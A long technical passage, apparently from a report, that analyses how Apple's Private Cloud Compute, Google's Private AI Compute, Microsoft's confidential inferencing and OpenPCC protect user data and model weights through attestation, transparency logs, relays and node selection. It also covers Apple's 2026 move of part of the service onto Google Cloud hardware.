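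Attestation has to cover the node's encryption key as well as its software. Otherwise an attacker could pass on a genuine node's statement but attach a different public key, and the device would encrypt the email for the attacker. *OpenPcc* shows one solution. The node submits its public key when it requests an attestation. The verifier, an outside service that checks the hardware's evidence, combines the key with a number it uses only once and includes a hash of the two in the signed statement. The device calculates the same hash from the key it has received:

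SHA-512(one-time number ‖ public key)

If the result differs from the one in the statement, the device stops. The same check catches an operator who attests one server and then sends the traffic to another, because the second server doesn't have the matching private key. An expiry time prevents anyone from using an old statement indefinitely.

*OpenPcc* also measured how long these checks take. Obtaining a new statement took about two seconds, but verifying one took only 1.5 milliseconds, so the prototype stores each statement and reuses it for several minutes. Spread over 100 requests, attestation added about 22 milliseconds to each. However, a device could go on trusting a node for a few minutes after something had changed. PCC uses different hardware, so its figures may differ, but any builder has to choose between speed and freshness.

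Mortensen treats a node whose software is missing from the log as a possible sign of compromise, perhaps a hijacked connection. The cause could also be a mistake, such as an engineer installing a release before logging it.

#### What attestation leaves open

A device can use a matching measurement to confirm which program is running, but not whether that program behaves well. Husain and Nguyen built a small test system to demonstrate this. They wrote two programs for processing photographs and put both on the approved list. One discarded each photograph afterwards, while the other also kept about 48 kilobytes of data of the kind used to train a model. The client accepted both programs and received identical images from them across 27 photographs. The researchers could use the retained data to reconstruct, almost perfectly, the 64-by-64-pixel version of each photograph that the program had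 learned from.

The experiment did not involve Apple's servers, and Husain and Nguyen do not suggest that Apple does this. They also approved the dishonest program themselves. In PCC, Apple would have to put such a program in the public log and later publish it, and a researcher might then find the extra code. How well the phone's check protects the user therefore depends on how well people examine the releases.

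Some requests also need more than one node. According to the contents page of Apple's Security Guide, as archived by ConductAtlas, nodes validate each other's attestations "on behalf of a user's device". The device checks the node it contacts, and that node checks the others before sharing data with them. This spares the device a lot of work, but a flaw in one node's checking software could expose data to a machine the device never checked.

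### Adding a release to the log

Once Apple adds a new release's measurements to the log, devices can accept nodes that run it. Apple publishes the software images, which researchers can download, within 90 days of the log entry or when the relevant software updates become available, whichever comes first.

A release could therefore handle requests for almost three months before outsiders can inspect it. The device checks that the release is in the log, which can be true before the image is public. During that time, the measurement protects users because Apple cannot run one program and later publish a cleaner one without the hashes differing. A researcher who found a privacy violation in the published image could show that Apple had approved that exact software, and when. This should deter Apple from logging a dishonest release, but it would not help users whose data the release had already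 exposed. An image still missing after 90 days, or one that did not match its measurement, would be a clear warning.

The log has to be append-only, or Apple could add a bad release, use it for a day and erase the entry. Mortensen describes the log as a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until one value, the root, represents the whole log, much like the Signed System Volume on a node. Erasing an entry would therefore change the root. To prove that one release is among 1,000, the operator needs to supply only about ten hashes, because each one halves the number of remaining possibilities. A similar proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's.

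Apple gives researchers tools that list the releases, download their images and check that the log is consistent. It has also published the source code that validates attestations on the user's device. Users can view the records in the Apple Intelligence Report, which lists transparency data on their device.

A dishonest operator could still try to keep two logs and show only certain people the one with an extra release. Each log would look consistent on its own, so researchers and devices have to compare the roots they hold for the same stage of the log. Different roots would mean that the operator had shown them different logs. The relay helps too, provided that devices also fetch the log through it, because the operator would not know which version to show to whom.

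An append-only log also keeps releases that turn out to have security flaws. If a device checked only that a release was in the log, it would keep accepting a flawed one after Apple had replaced it. Mortensen likewise notes that being in the log does not make software trustworthy, and that the client needs a policy for which entries to accept. Anyone building a similar system should decide how to retire a release before publishing the first one.

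### Limiting each request to a few nodes

Even with all these checks, Apple assumes that a skilled attacker may eventually control a few genuine nodes. It therefore uses **target diffusion**, routing requests independently of the user's identity and the request's content. The load balancer returns a subset of the nodes, and the device encrypts the request for those nodes only.

Apple's announcement does not give the size of the subset, so the following numbers are only an illustration. Suppose the fleet has N = 10,000 nodes, an attacker controls c = 10 of them, and the load balancer chooses k = 50 at random for each request. The chance that the subset includes at least one bad node is

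P = 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k) ≈ 4.9%

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k nodes from N. Only one of the 50 normally receives the request, and the chance that it is a bad one is 10 / 10,000, or 0.1 per cent.

The two percentages apply to different attackers. Someone who controls only the ten nodes can read 0.1 per cent of requests. Someone who can also copy the encrypted traffic inside the data centre can read any request whose subset included one of those nodes, which is 4.9 per cent of all requests. The size of the subset affects only the second figure.

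| Nodes that can decrypt each request | Chance that at least one is bad |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 0.5% |
| 50 | 4.9% |
| 500 | 40% |
| All 10,000 | 100% |

A subset of one node would be safest, but the device would have to start again if that node was busy or had just failed, whereas a larger subset gives the load balancer more choice. Requests that use several nodes also carry more risk. If a request passed through four randomly chosen nodes instead of one, the chance of reaching a bad node would rise from 0.1 to about 0.4 per cent.

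A small percentage can still affect many people. A service that handled a million requests an hour would expose 1,000 of them. If the attacker kept control for 50 days, someone who made 20 requests a day would have a 63 per cent chance of sending at least one to a bad node. The attacker might also recognise the person from the text of a request, since an email usually contains names.

The attacker cannot choose whose email to read. The chance of capturing one particular email equals the share of nodes the attacker controls, so a 50% chance would require 5,000 of the 10,000. An attack that large would have to get past the factory checks, the ceremonies and the data-centre staff thousands of times. Trail of Bits wrote in 2024 that nobody had applied this idea to machine learning before, and noted that it also limits the damage from hardware that leaks data.

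The calculation assumes the load balancer is honest. An attacker who controlled it could put a bad node in every subset and send every request to that node. The attacker still could not single out one user, because the load balancer can't identify who sent a request, so the attacker would have to change the selection for everyone. Apple says the selection is "statistically auditable", meaning that an unfair pattern should show up in the data.

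With 50 nodes chosen from 10,000, each node should appear in 0.5 per cent of subsets. An auditor who collected 1,000 subsets would expect to see each node about five times, and would immediately notice one that appeared in all of them. A cautious attacker whose nodes appeared only twice as often as they should would be harder to catch. The auditor would see each of those nodes about ten times, but roughly 300 honest nodes would also appear at least that often by chance. With 100,000 subsets, the bad nodes would appear about 1,000 times each and the honest ones about 500, give or take a few dozen, so the auditor could easily tell them apart.

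A real audit is harder because Apple's load balancer favours nodes that are likely to be ready, so honest nodes will appear at different rates depending on which model they run and how busy they are. The auditor needs to know what a fair selection looks like under those conditions, or the attacker's preference for certain nodes could pass for ordinary load balancing.

Target diffusion works less well in a small fleet. For the company with 200 servers for law firms, one bad server would receive 0.5 per cent of all requests, fifty times its share in a fleet of 10,000. If each request were encrypted to a subset of five servers, the bad server could decrypt 2.5 per cent. If each firm had its own customised model, the load balancer could identify the firm from the model's name in the routing information, and an attacker could send that firm's requests to the bad server without breaking the relay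 or the tokens. The company could avoid this by running the same model for every firm and putting each firm's instructions inside the encrypted request.

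## Building the same protection on Google's and Microsoft's systems

Google and Microsoft have each designed a cloud AI service with much the same aims as Private Cloud Compute (PCC). Unlike Apple's own servers, theirs use separate chips for the CPU, the accelerator and security, often from different companies, so the designers also had to protect the connections between the chips.

### How Google's Private AI Compute works

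Google announced Private AI Compute in November 2025. Phones use it to send sensitive material, such as screen contents or private messages, to Gemini models too large to run on the device. According to Google's technical brief *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), nobody except the user can access this data, not even Google.

Ordinary servers and TPUs both handle the readable data. The servers receive requests, assign them to TPUs and filter the answers. They use SEV-SNP, AMD's form of confidential computing, which encrypts a virtual machine's memory and isolates it from the host computer's software. The "one seamless Google stack" that Yagnik described therefore relies on AMD to isolate its CPU work. SEV-SNP doesn't cover the TPUs, which run the model, so Google built a "hardened TPU platform", beginning with its sixth-generation chip, Trillium. The platform has no remote shell, and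 Google considers its protection comparable to that of an ordinary isolated environment.

Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, describe the system in detail. They reviewed it for NCC Group, a security consultancy that Google hired. A request to summarise an email would take this route:

1. The phone proves to an issuing server that it is a genuine device and receives a blindly signed token, much as in PCC.
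2. It connects through a relay that Cloudflare or Fastly operates, which hides the phone's network address from Google.
3. It sends the email through an encrypted channel to a frontend server.
4. A second server chooses a TPU, which produces the summary.
5. A third server checks the summary against Google's policies and looks for copyrighted text before the summary returns to the phone.

Google's servers check each other before exchanging data. Each server creates a key pair when it starts. Borg Prime, the system that assigns work across Google's network, checks the server's attestation and signs a short-lived token for its public key. Two servers connect only if each presents a valid token, which shows that Borg Prime has approved its software.

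A phone using Google's Private AI Compute checks the server less directly than an iPhone does. Google builds a public key into the phone's software and holds the matching private key in an internal service called Keystore. Keystore decrypts data for a frontend server only if that server presents a token from Borg Prime. An iPhone compares a node's attestation with a public log itself, whereas the phone using Private AI Compute relies on Google's internal systems to make the comparison.

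Google publishes a hash of each application before the application handles any traffic, and Pixel owners can see in their network logs when the phone has used the service. In November 2025 outsiders could not yet inspect the attestations, but Google planned to allow this and to let them examine more of the code. Open-source software running in isolation adds up usage data and releases only anonymous totals.

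### What NCC Group examined

Ten NCC consultants spent 100 person-days on the project in 2025. They spent 21 days reviewing the architecture, 64 reviewing individual components and 15 on the public report.

The consultants read all the frontend server's source code and examined the relay, the transparency log and the open-source library that sets up encrypted sessions. They did not examine the AMD platform or the phone apps. They looked at the hardened TPU platform as part of the architecture but did not study it in detail. The review therefore provides little evidence about either technology that isolates readable data.

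NCC also reviewed some parts of the scope in less depth than others. It checked more than 370 connections to other Google services only lightly, to find any that might affect privacy. It read the rules that limit administrators' access but did not test whether the servers enforced them. The consultants had no permission to run their own test to confirm that a crashing program would not save its memory to a file, so they watched over a shared screen while Google made three programs crash.

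#### The timing leak

The issuing server can identify the phone requesting a token, but the inference server receives the request that follows shortly afterwards without the sender's identity. An insider who could see the timestamps on both servers might use them to link the request to the phone. The handshake makes this easier because each of its four steps narrows the period in which the request can arrive.

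If a request always arrives within two seconds of its handshake, each handshake has about 1,000 possible matches when the service receives 500 requests a second, but usually only one when it receives a request every ten seconds. Message size can also narrow the possible matches, because the system does not pad messages to a standard length. Someone who regularly uploads long documents could stand out even at a busy time.

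Anderson and colleagues call timing the most prominent privacy risk in the system, because a single insider could try the attack and would probably not be caught. They rated the overall risk as medium and judged the attack hard to carry out. Google replied that the risk was theoretical and that heavy traffic obscures the pattern, and NCC understood that a fix was in development. In its brief, Google calls picking out one user's traffic "computationally infeasible", but comparing timestamps takes very little computation, and the claim goes further than NCC's findings support. PCC reduces this risk by having devices collect tokens in batches beforehand.

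#### The attestation faults

The session library did not verify a complete record of the messages exchanged while setting up a connection, so an attacker may be able to change some of them unnoticed. NCC could not determine whether this was exploitable in practice. It also found weaknesses in how the frontend server checks the certificates that phones use to prove they are genuine. These weaknesses matter more for keeping out unauthorised users than for protecting the contents of a request.

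NCC also described a weakness that was too hypothetical to count as a formal finding. One function checks that each successful attestation result belongs to the current connection. If there are no successful results, the function still reports success. NCC found no way to cause this, but recommended that the function fail if it has verified nothing. Anyone writing similar code can test for the mistake by giving the function an empty list.

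In a related flaw, a tool for auditors printed back whatever text it received, so an attacker could make it appear to confirm a fake release. Google says it has fixed the tool.

NCC reported 11 findings, none of which it rated high or critical. The table lists the six to which there was a specific response.

| Finding | Risk | Google's response |
|---|---|---|
| Message queues can grow without limit | Medium | Working on a fix |
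| Phones or servers can send unlimited attestation data | Medium | Working on a fix |
| Timing can reveal who sent a request | Medium | Calls the risk theoretical; fix in development |
| No complete record of the connection set-up | Low | Designing a fix |
| A malicious app can use up a phone's certificate quota | Low | Reviewing it; other controls may already prevent it |
| A crash-investigation tool shows programs' error messages | Informational | Says its software removes user data from logs |

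For the other five, Google gave only a general promise to address NCC's findings. Two of the five concerned stolen device keys or manufacturers' certificates. Two others were the weak certificate checking and inaccurate documentation in the session library. The fifth was that Google and a relay operator could identify users by sharing their records, perhaps under a court order. According to Mortensen, Cloudflare also operates Apple's relay, so both companies depend partly on Cloudflare.

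#### Whether Google could still read the data

Anderson and colleagues conclude that the design protects users well against a dishonest employee, but that Google as an organisation could still expose users' data. Google could make Borg Prime issue a false token to an altered frontend server, which would then copy each request elsewhere. They consider this risk unavoidable because the company that designs a chip can always add a hidden way for data to leave it.

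That argument holds for the TPU but is weaker for Borg Prime. If phones compared attestations with a public log, Google would have to record an altered server's software in the log or defeat the hardware's attestation to use that server. Google's plan to open its attestations to experts would be a step towards this. At the time of the review, only Google and auditors with access to its internal systems could check whether the service had been compromised.

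### Microsoft's security hardware

Microsoft rents servers to customers who run their own software on them, so its hardware has to separate customers from one another and from Microsoft's management systems. According to Microsoft's *Protecting Azure Infrastructure from silicon to systems*, a controller called Azure Boost runs the management software, while the customer's programs run on the main CPU. An attacker who took over the CPU would still have to get into the controller to reach the management software. Administrators control a server remotely through another module, which has its own root of trust and checks its firmware before running it.

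The Azure Integrated HSM is a chip that stores and uses cryptographic keys. Servers usually send requests over the network to a central group of key-storage machines, as Kelly (2025) explains in *Azure Secure Hardware Architecture*. With a chip in each server, a program can instead request a signature or decryption locally, and it never receives the key. According to Microsoft's *Enforcing trust and transparency*, every new Azure server has the chip, and outsiders can read its firmware and an independent audit report.

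Microsoft also developed Caliptra with AMD, Google and NVIDIA. It is an open-source root of trust that chip designers can build into their own processors. The design has about 1.64 million logic gates, nearly a third of which belong to an accelerator for cryptography that should resist quantum computers. Researchers can study Caliptra's circuits, unlike those of Apple's Secure Enclave, which makes mistakes easier to find. However, they cannot tell from the design alone whether a factory followed it exactly.

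Microsoft uses confidential computing to keep the host out of the customer's virtual machine and focuses on hardening the software inside, whereas Apple stripped down the host's operating system. Microsoft's *Azure AI Confidential Inferencing*, a technical post from September 2024, describes a minimal disk image for this purpose. A tree of hashes covers the whole image, much like the Signed System Volume on Apple's nodes. A fixed policy lists which programs the machine may start and with what settings, so an administrator of the wider system cannot add another program.

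Russinovich (2026), in *Attested, Transparent, Sovereign*, describes a design called the Virtual Data Diode, in which the host is checked again. The hypervisor, the host software that runs the virtual machines, proves its identity and enforces an approved list of network connections. This is meant to stop data from leaving even if an attacker has taken over the service inside the virtual machine. Confidential computing alone would not stop such a leak, because it protects a program from the host but not from flaws in the program itself.

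### Confidential inference on rented GPUs

Microsoft's 2024 design for private AI runs on AMD processors and NVIDIA H100 GPUs. A request passes through four steps:

1. The user's software fetches a public key from a key-management service, along with evidence of how the service created the key and which software may use the private half.
2. It checks the evidence, encrypts the prompt and sends it to Azure. The load balancers and billing systems see only encrypted text.
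3. An isolated virtual machine receives the request. If it doesn't yet have the private key, it sends its attestation to the key-management service, which releases the key only to approved software.
4. The virtual machine decrypts the prompt, runs the model and encrypts the answer.

The CPU and GPU also have to set up a secure connection. When the machine starts, the GPU signs a report on its firmware and settings, using a key derived from a secret NVIDIA installed at the factory. The CPU checks the report, and the two chips then encrypt everything they send each other. The data is unencrypted in the GPU's memory, but hardware barriers keep even privileged host software from reaching it.

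All users encrypt their prompts with the same public key, and any approved machine can obtain the private one. Microsoft chose this so that a load balancer can send a request to any free machine and a new machine can start work at once. But it gives up Apple's practice of encrypting each request for only a few nodes. An attacker who extracted the private key from one machine and copied the encrypted traffic could read every request made with that key. Microsoft replaces the key periodically to limit how many requests a stolen key would expose.

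Hiding the user's network address is optional in this design. A customer can route requests through a relay outside Azure. A business can run its own relay, which can check which employee is making a request and attach a token that identifies only the company. Microsoft can then bill the company without learning which employee used the service. This solves the billing problem that Mortensen raised, at least for business customers.

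Microsoft can install an urgent repair without waiting for users to approve it if it first records the new version in a public ledger. Outsiders cannot always read the software behind an entry, because some OpenAI models use proprietary code. For those models, Microsoft relies on limits on network and disk access to show that the code cannot leak data. These limits also help with the problem Husain and Nguyen demonstrated, in which an approved program quietly kept part of its input, but only if they block every way for the program to send or store the data.

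Very little of this has reached ordinary customers as a finished service. Microsoft announced a preview of confidential inferencing in 2024. Kelly still listed it as a preview in 2025, as did Russinovich in 2026, and both listed it only for Whisper, a speech-to-text model. A customer who wants a private language model can rent confidential virtual machines with H100 GPUs, which are generally available, and assemble the rest. According to Microsoft's *General Availability*, the protection slows most models negligibly. Small models slow down more, because encrypting traffic between the chips takes a larger share of their running time.

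The largest models need many GPUs. In November 2026, Microsoft's *Confidential AI at rack scale* announced a technology preview of confidential computing on Vera Rubin NVL72, NVIDIA's system of 72 linked GPUs. Until that is generally available, customers have fewer ways to protect a model that does not fit on a single H100.

### Whether Maia offers comparable isolation

Microsoft has published nothing showing that its Maia accelerators can isolate data in this way. When it announced Maia 200, Microsoft said that Azure's management software provides security, telemetry and diagnostics for the chip and the rack. The announcement doesn't mention attestation, memory encryption or keeping data from the operator. A diagram of the earlier Maia 100 in Russinovich's *Inside Microsoft AI hardware innovation* includes a block labelled "Security Management" but doesn't explain what it does.

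*Announcing Cobalt 200* (Bilgin and Stemen, 2025) says that Microsoft's other custom processor, a CPU, encrypts its memory by default and supports Arm's technology for isolating virtual machines from the host. Maia might have such features without Microsoft having described them, but since Microsoft advertises them on Cobalt, a buyer who needs this protection should assume that Maia lacks it until Microsoft documents otherwise.

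If so, Microsoft gets its cost savings from one accelerator and its privacy protection from another. An email that Copilot summarises on Maia would depend on Microsoft's policies, while the same email on a confidential H100 would have technical protection. Google designed its TPUs to provide both cost savings and privacy protection. A company planning its own accelerator may be unable to add isolation after the chip is finished, so it has to decide before the design is complete whether the chip will ever handle data that its staff must not see.

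### The three designs compared

The table uses the five requirements that Apple set for PCC. Apple's column covers its original servers, Google's covers its service as of November 2025, and Microsoft's covers its design for confidential inferencing, which is still in preview.

| Requirement | Apple | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stateless computation | Deletes each request, recycles memory and changes the storage key at restart | Keeps data only in memory and discards it after the session | Discards prompts after use; programs run on a read-only disk |
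| Enforceable guarantees | Secure boot and a fixed list of programs on Apple's chip | AMD isolation for CPUs; hardened platform for TPUs | AMD and NVIDIA isolation; a fixed policy on programs |
| No privileged runtime access | No shell or debugger, even in an emergency | No shell or emergency access; repairs require a fresh installation | Administrators stay outside the isolated machine |
| Non-targetability | Relay, anonymous tokens and a few nodes per request | Relay and anonymous tokens | Same code and key for all users; relay optional |
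| Verifiable transparency | The device checks each node against a public log | The phone trusts a key that Google's systems control | The client checks evidence that only recorded software can get the key |
| **What outsiders can inspect** | Software images and some source code, but no chip circuits | Hashes, the session library and NCC's summary; more for invited auditors | Ledger entries and some source code, but not all model code |

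Apple's service gives outsiders more to examine than any other that people already use. Microsoft's design would let users check more for themselves than Google's did, and Caliptra opens up a layer that Apple keeps closed. But Google's service runs current Gemini models for people's phones, while Microsoft's preview only transcribes speech.

### OpenPCC and building without owning the stack

The OpenPCC prototype runs on Intel and NVIDIA chips and is designed to provide the same protection as Apple's system without its developers owning any of the hardware. Because the software is open source, several companies could use it and share the work of finding its flaws.

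A merchant chip's attestation can show that the processor is genuine and runs the expected software, but not whether somebody has opened the server and attached a probe. A company that buys its own machines could copy some of the checks Apple makes at the factory and on arrival, but one that rents them has to rely on the cloud operator for them.

Even with open code, each operator needs a public log of its own releases. Researchers may not examine the releases of a service with few users, so its operator might have to pay for reviews, as Google did.

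The company with 200 servers for law firms could combine parts of several designs. It could base its software on OpenPCC and, like Apple, encrypt each request for only a few servers instead of sharing one key across the fleet. Microsoft's relay would suit the law firms well, because each firm could hide its lawyers' identities and still receive a single bill.

### Protecting a model's weights

A model's weights can be very expensive to produce, and an employee who copies them takes the whole model. The technology that hides prompts from administrators can also hide the weights from them. In *NVIDIA and Microsoft Expand Accelerated Computing From Azure to Windows PCs*, Salvator (2026) says that one purpose of the two companies' work on confidential computing is to protect proprietary models.

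The owner encrypts the weights and stores only the encrypted copy on the servers' disks. When a machine starts, it sends its attestation to a key-management service. The service compares the software's measurements with a policy and releases the decryption key only if they match. The machine then decrypts the weights inside isolated memory. An administrator who copies the disk gets only the encrypted weights. If an administrator alters the software to export the weights, its measurements change and the service withholds the key.

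Limits on outgoing data protect weights much better than prompts. A model with 400 billion weights at one byte each takes up 400 gigabytes. A server that produces 5,000 tokens a second, at about four bytes each, needs to send only 20 kilobytes a second. At that rate, copying the model would take about 230 days, while an eight-kilobyte email could leave in less than half a second. An attacker with 100 servers could divide the model among them and finish in just over two days, but would have to replace all the servers' normal answers with stolen data, which users would notice.

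The two uses also involve different attackers. A user wants protection from the whole company that operates the service, so it matters that Google's phones rely on Google's own checks. A company protecting its own weights mainly fears individual employees and intruders, so it can run the checks itself. An internal system such as Borg Prime may be good enough, provided no single person can change its rules.

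If the model belongs to someone other than the cloud operator, the owner needs to control the policy that releases the key. Otherwise the operator could approve altered software and use it to obtain the weights. But waiting for the owner to approve every update can delay an urgent security repair, so the two companies should agree in advance how quickly the owner will respond. Microsoft's method of recording a change before using it is a compromise. It lets the operator act quickly and lets the owner prove later what the operator did, but the weights may already have been taken by then.

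These measures protect only the copies of the weights on inference servers. The engineers who train a model usually need to work with its weights, and a backup or test copy elsewhere may lack this protection. A company should therefore start by finding every copy and reducing their number. Even then, a customer could train a competing model on the service's answers without access to the weights.

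## Running Apple's design on rented servers

In June 2026 Apple began running part of Private Cloud Compute (PCC) on Google-owned machines that combine chips from Google, Intel and NVIDIA. Apple had built the first version around a single chip of its own, so it had to find a substitute for almost everything that chip did.

### Why Apple went to Google

In its announcement, Apple mentions only the demands of the work, which includes complex reasoning and agentic tasks, where a model operates other software. Stan (2026), in *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC*, reports that the model behind the new Siri has 1.2 trillion weights and runs on NVIDIA's B200 GPUs. At one byte each, the weights would take up 1.2 terabytes, far more than one chip can hold.

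The chips in Apple's own PCC servers are probably modified M2 Ultras, according to 9to5Mac's *Some Apple AI servers are reportedly sitting unused on warehouse shelves*. The desktop M2 Ultra holds up to 192 gigabytes and reads 800 gigabytes per second. NVIDIA's B200 holds about 180 gigabytes and reads about 8,000 gigabytes per second. The model would need at least seven of either chip, but the NVIDIA chips would read its weights ten times as fast, and reading speed usually limits how quickly a model produces tokens. Apple could in principle have matched that speed with about 70 of its own chips, but they would have had to exchange results at every layer of the model.

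Reports differ on how much of the model is Google's. Mendes (2026), in *Report details Apple’s plan to use Nvidia chips for the Gemini-powered Siri*, quotes the technology publication The Information, which described a licensed version of Gemini. iDrop News' *Siri Isn’t Gemini* argues that Apple's models are only related to Gemini, because Google helped build them from scratch to Apple's specifications. Apple's description, "custom-built in collaboration with Google", is closer to the second account.

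Apple has not explained why it chose NVIDIA's GPUs over Google's TPUs, which it had used to train the models. One possible reason is that Google did not announce its first confidential TPU, the TPU 8tx, until November, as TechRadar reported. Apple's security rules may also have favoured a GPU. They require some components to be verified through two independent vendors, which is easier when Google makes the security chip and another company makes the accelerator.

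Apple still runs PCC on its own chips in parallel, as InfoQ points out, so the headline on Richmond's *Apple Will Run Advanced AI Model on Nvidia GPUs via Google Cloud* (2026) is wrong to describe Apple as "Ditching Private Infrastructure". In August, iClarified's *Leaked Images Show Alleged Apple M5 Server for Private Cloud Compute* (2026) included photographs of a chassis with room for up to 32 Apple silicon boards. If the photographs are genuine, Apple is still investing in its own servers.

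### The reports of idle servers

The less flattering explanation for the move comes from The Information, which reported several months earlier that Apple used only about 10 per cent of its PCC capacity on average and had finished servers sitting in warehouses. 9to5Mac and AppleInsider only summarised that report, so their articles do not confirm it.

According to 9to5Mac's summary, people had used the first Apple Intelligence features less than Apple expected. Apple's finance staff disliked buying duplicate equipment for teams that could not share servers, but did not want to spend billions on replacing it. The report also described PCC's software as slow and awkward to update, which is plausible since Apple has to sign and log every release.

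AppleInsider called the report inconsistent because it accused Apple of both spending too little on its own servers and leaving them unused. The report seemed to assume that Apple rented servers to save money, although renting costs money too. AppleInsider also noted that the report did not mention the servers Apple had been producing in Houston.

The first of these objections is weaker than it looks, because a company can have too many servers for small models and none that can run a large one well, and separate teams make the waste worse. AppleInsider's other points do leave gaps, particularly because average use of 10 per cent doesn't show how heavily the servers are used at busy times. If demand at the busiest hour were four times the average, 60 per cent of the fleet would still be idle. Demand would have to reach ten times the average to use the whole fleet.

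Before Apple's announcement, The Information correctly reported that some Siri requests would run on NVIDIA chips in Google's cloud. It also named one of its sources on the divided systems, Igor Naverniouk, a former Apple engineer who had worked on the new Siri and described technology choices at Apple as "siloed". The 10 per cent figure, however, comes from unnamed former employees. It may well be roughly right, but it isn't reliable enough to use as a precise input to a cost calculation.

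If the reports are accurate, Apple moved to rented servers mainly because its own were wrong for its new model. Cost may also have been a factor, as the analyst firm ABI Research notes that Apple saves money by using existing cloud infrastructure instead of building more servers. Jonathan Sandhu, a systems architect quoted by InfoQ, sees the new security design as a solution to "a business dependency problem". On this view, Apple first needed Google's models and then had to find a private way to run them.

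### How a rented node replaces Apple's chip

The table compares the two kinds of PCC node.

| Job | Apple's own node | Node in Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Running the model | GPU inside Apple silicon | NVIDIA Blackwell GPU |
| Isolating the data | One chip and a cut-down iOS | Intel TDX on the CPU; NVIDIA's confidential computing on the GPU |
| Starting the machine safely | Fixed program in Apple silicon, with the Secure Enclave | Google's Titan chip |
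| Running the host machine | Apple's operating system | Open-source software that Apple and Google developed together |
| Holding the decryption keys | Secure Enclave | A separate isolated virtual machine |
| Keeping out altered servers | Factory images, seals and certificates | A ledger of every machine; at least two roots of trust for sensitive parts |

Apple has not published the full start-up sequence, but the parts probably work together like this:

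1. Titan checks the machine's firmware as it starts.
2. The open-source host software loads, and the hardware measures it so that attestation can cover it.
3. Intel TDX creates the isolated virtual machines, including the one that holds the keys.
4. The GPU proves that it is genuine and sets up an encrypted connection with the CPU.
5. The user's device checks the attestation before it encrypts a request for the node.

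#### The host software

Confidential computing normally treats the host, the software that runs underneath the virtual machines, as untrusted and relies on the processor to keep it out of their memory. But an attacker who controls the host can sometimes learn secrets without reading that memory, through side-channel attacks such as measuring how long an operation takes or which parts of the processor's cache are busy.

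Apple therefore applies its own rules to the host as well. In *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), two Google engineering leaders, say that the two companies wrote the open-source host software so that outsiders could inspect it. Attestation shows whether a node is running that software. To mount a side-channel attack from the host, an attacker would first have to break into the approved software or get a malicious version approved.

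#### The ledger and the two roots of trust

A server that an attacker slipped into the fleet would have no entry in Apple's ledger, and adding an entry later would leave a permanent record. The ledger cannot show whether a listed server has changed since Apple recorded it.

The two roots of trust guard against a dishonest or compromised vendor. An attacker who stole the secret that lets an Intel processor sign its attestations could forge Intel's statement about a server, but would also need a matching statement from a second vendor. If each vendor had a 1 per cent chance of such a failure in a given year, and the failures were independent, the chance of both failing in the same year would be 0.01 per cent.

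Failures may not be independent, since someone who can open a server has access to all its chips. Apple also applies the rule only to components that an attacker could use to leak user data. The rule protects the attestation, not the isolation, so if a flaw in Intel's processor let an attacker read protected memory, the data would leak even if both vendors' statements were correct.

#### The virtual machine for keys

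On Apple's own node, the Secure Enclave keeps the private keys away from the main processor. The Google machines have no Secure Enclave, so Apple puts the keys in a virtual machine that receives no outside input and is separate from the software that handles users' requests.

A malicious request might exploit a flaw in the inference software and expose other requests passing through the same program. But the attacker would not find the node's private key in that program, so could not use it to decrypt traffic copied earlier or to set up a false node. The security company Fortanix describes the arrangement differently in *Apple just made the case for confidential AI for all of us*, with keys going to any workload that first proves its integrity. The two are not equivalent, because an attacker who takes over a program that has received a key can steal it.

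#### Requests that use tools

None of these parts controls what an agentic model sends elsewhere. If a user asks the model to find a restaurant near tomorrow's meeting, it may have to query a server outside PCC, and the query could reveal where the meeting is.

The contents list of Apple's Security Guide, which ConductAtlas archived in July, includes a PCC Agent that coordinates tool use across PCC nodes and private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique for fetching a record without revealing which one. The simplest version is to download the whole database and search it privately. Practical versions transfer much less data, but they need a database designed for the purpose, and the operator of an ordinary restaurant website would still see the search.

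### What Apple has published since June

PCC on Google Cloud opened before all its protections were in place. Apple announced on 8 June that it would be "gradually ramping towards the complete set of protections" during a summer preview, but did not say which protections were missing at the start. A user cannot work this out from a phone's acceptance of a node, because the phone accepts whatever Apple has approved.

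Apple promised to follow its announcement with a talk at the Confidential Computing Summit later in June, an update to the Security Guide, and details of the research programme. It gave the talk. The Guide has changed twice since the announcement, but there is little sign that either change was the promised update.

ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) dates the larger change to 7 July, when Apple added 45 sentences to the Guide's opening page. ConductAtlas classed it as an expansion of the documentation, not a change to the system. The new contents list has chapters on agents, image generation and speech, but Google Cloud, NVIDIA, Intel TDX and Titan do not appear in its headings. Its entry on the root of trust still describes "custom-built server hardware", which fits Apple's own nodes better than rented ones. Apple made a smaller change on 14 August, and that version was still current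 on 21 October, according to ConductAtlas' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Security Guide*. ConductAtlas tracks only the opening page, so it would miss any details Apple added inside a chapter.

The accountants' reports do not supply the missing information because the latest period Ernst & Young examined ended on 30 April 2026, more than five weeks before the announcement.

Apple does not appear to have said that the full protections are now in place. They may be, since the summer has passed and Apple may not have announced it. Until Apple publishes the design or confirms that the preview has ended, the June list is best treated, when comparing services, as commitments that Apple may have only partly carried out.

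In a post on Apple's developer forum, *Private Cloud Compute trust model across multiple cloud vendors*, a developer asked whether the original guarantees hold on every vendor's hardware and whether a business could keep its requests in one region. The second question matters to hospitals and banks that must process data in a particular country. According to InfoQ, Apple has not disclosed which Google Cloud regions it uses.

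### Apple's scale for rating private AI services

At the summit, Apple's head of security engineering, Ivan Krstić, presented a four-level scale. The first two columns below follow Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026), and the third gives an example of what could still go wrong at each level.

| Level | Protection | Remaining danger |
|---|---|---|
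| 0 | Mostly company policy | An administrator ignores the policy |
| 1 | A sealed environment that auditors can check, with a measured start-up and tamper-resistant logs | The operator singles out one user |
| 2 | Public verification, anonymous login and non-targetability | An attacker alters the hardware or uses a side channel |
| 3 | Defences against those attacks, and less trust in the cloud provider | Approved software contains a flaw that nobody has found |

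Apple wrote the scale on which it ranks itself, and Level 3, which it calls "Frontier Security and Privacy", closely matches what it had announced two weeks earlier. A company with other priorities might have given the top level to a system with fewer suppliers, or to one whose chip designs anyone could inspect. Apple's servers might score worse on openness to inspection than a server with Caliptra, the open-source root of trust that Microsoft developed with AMD, Google and NVIDIA.

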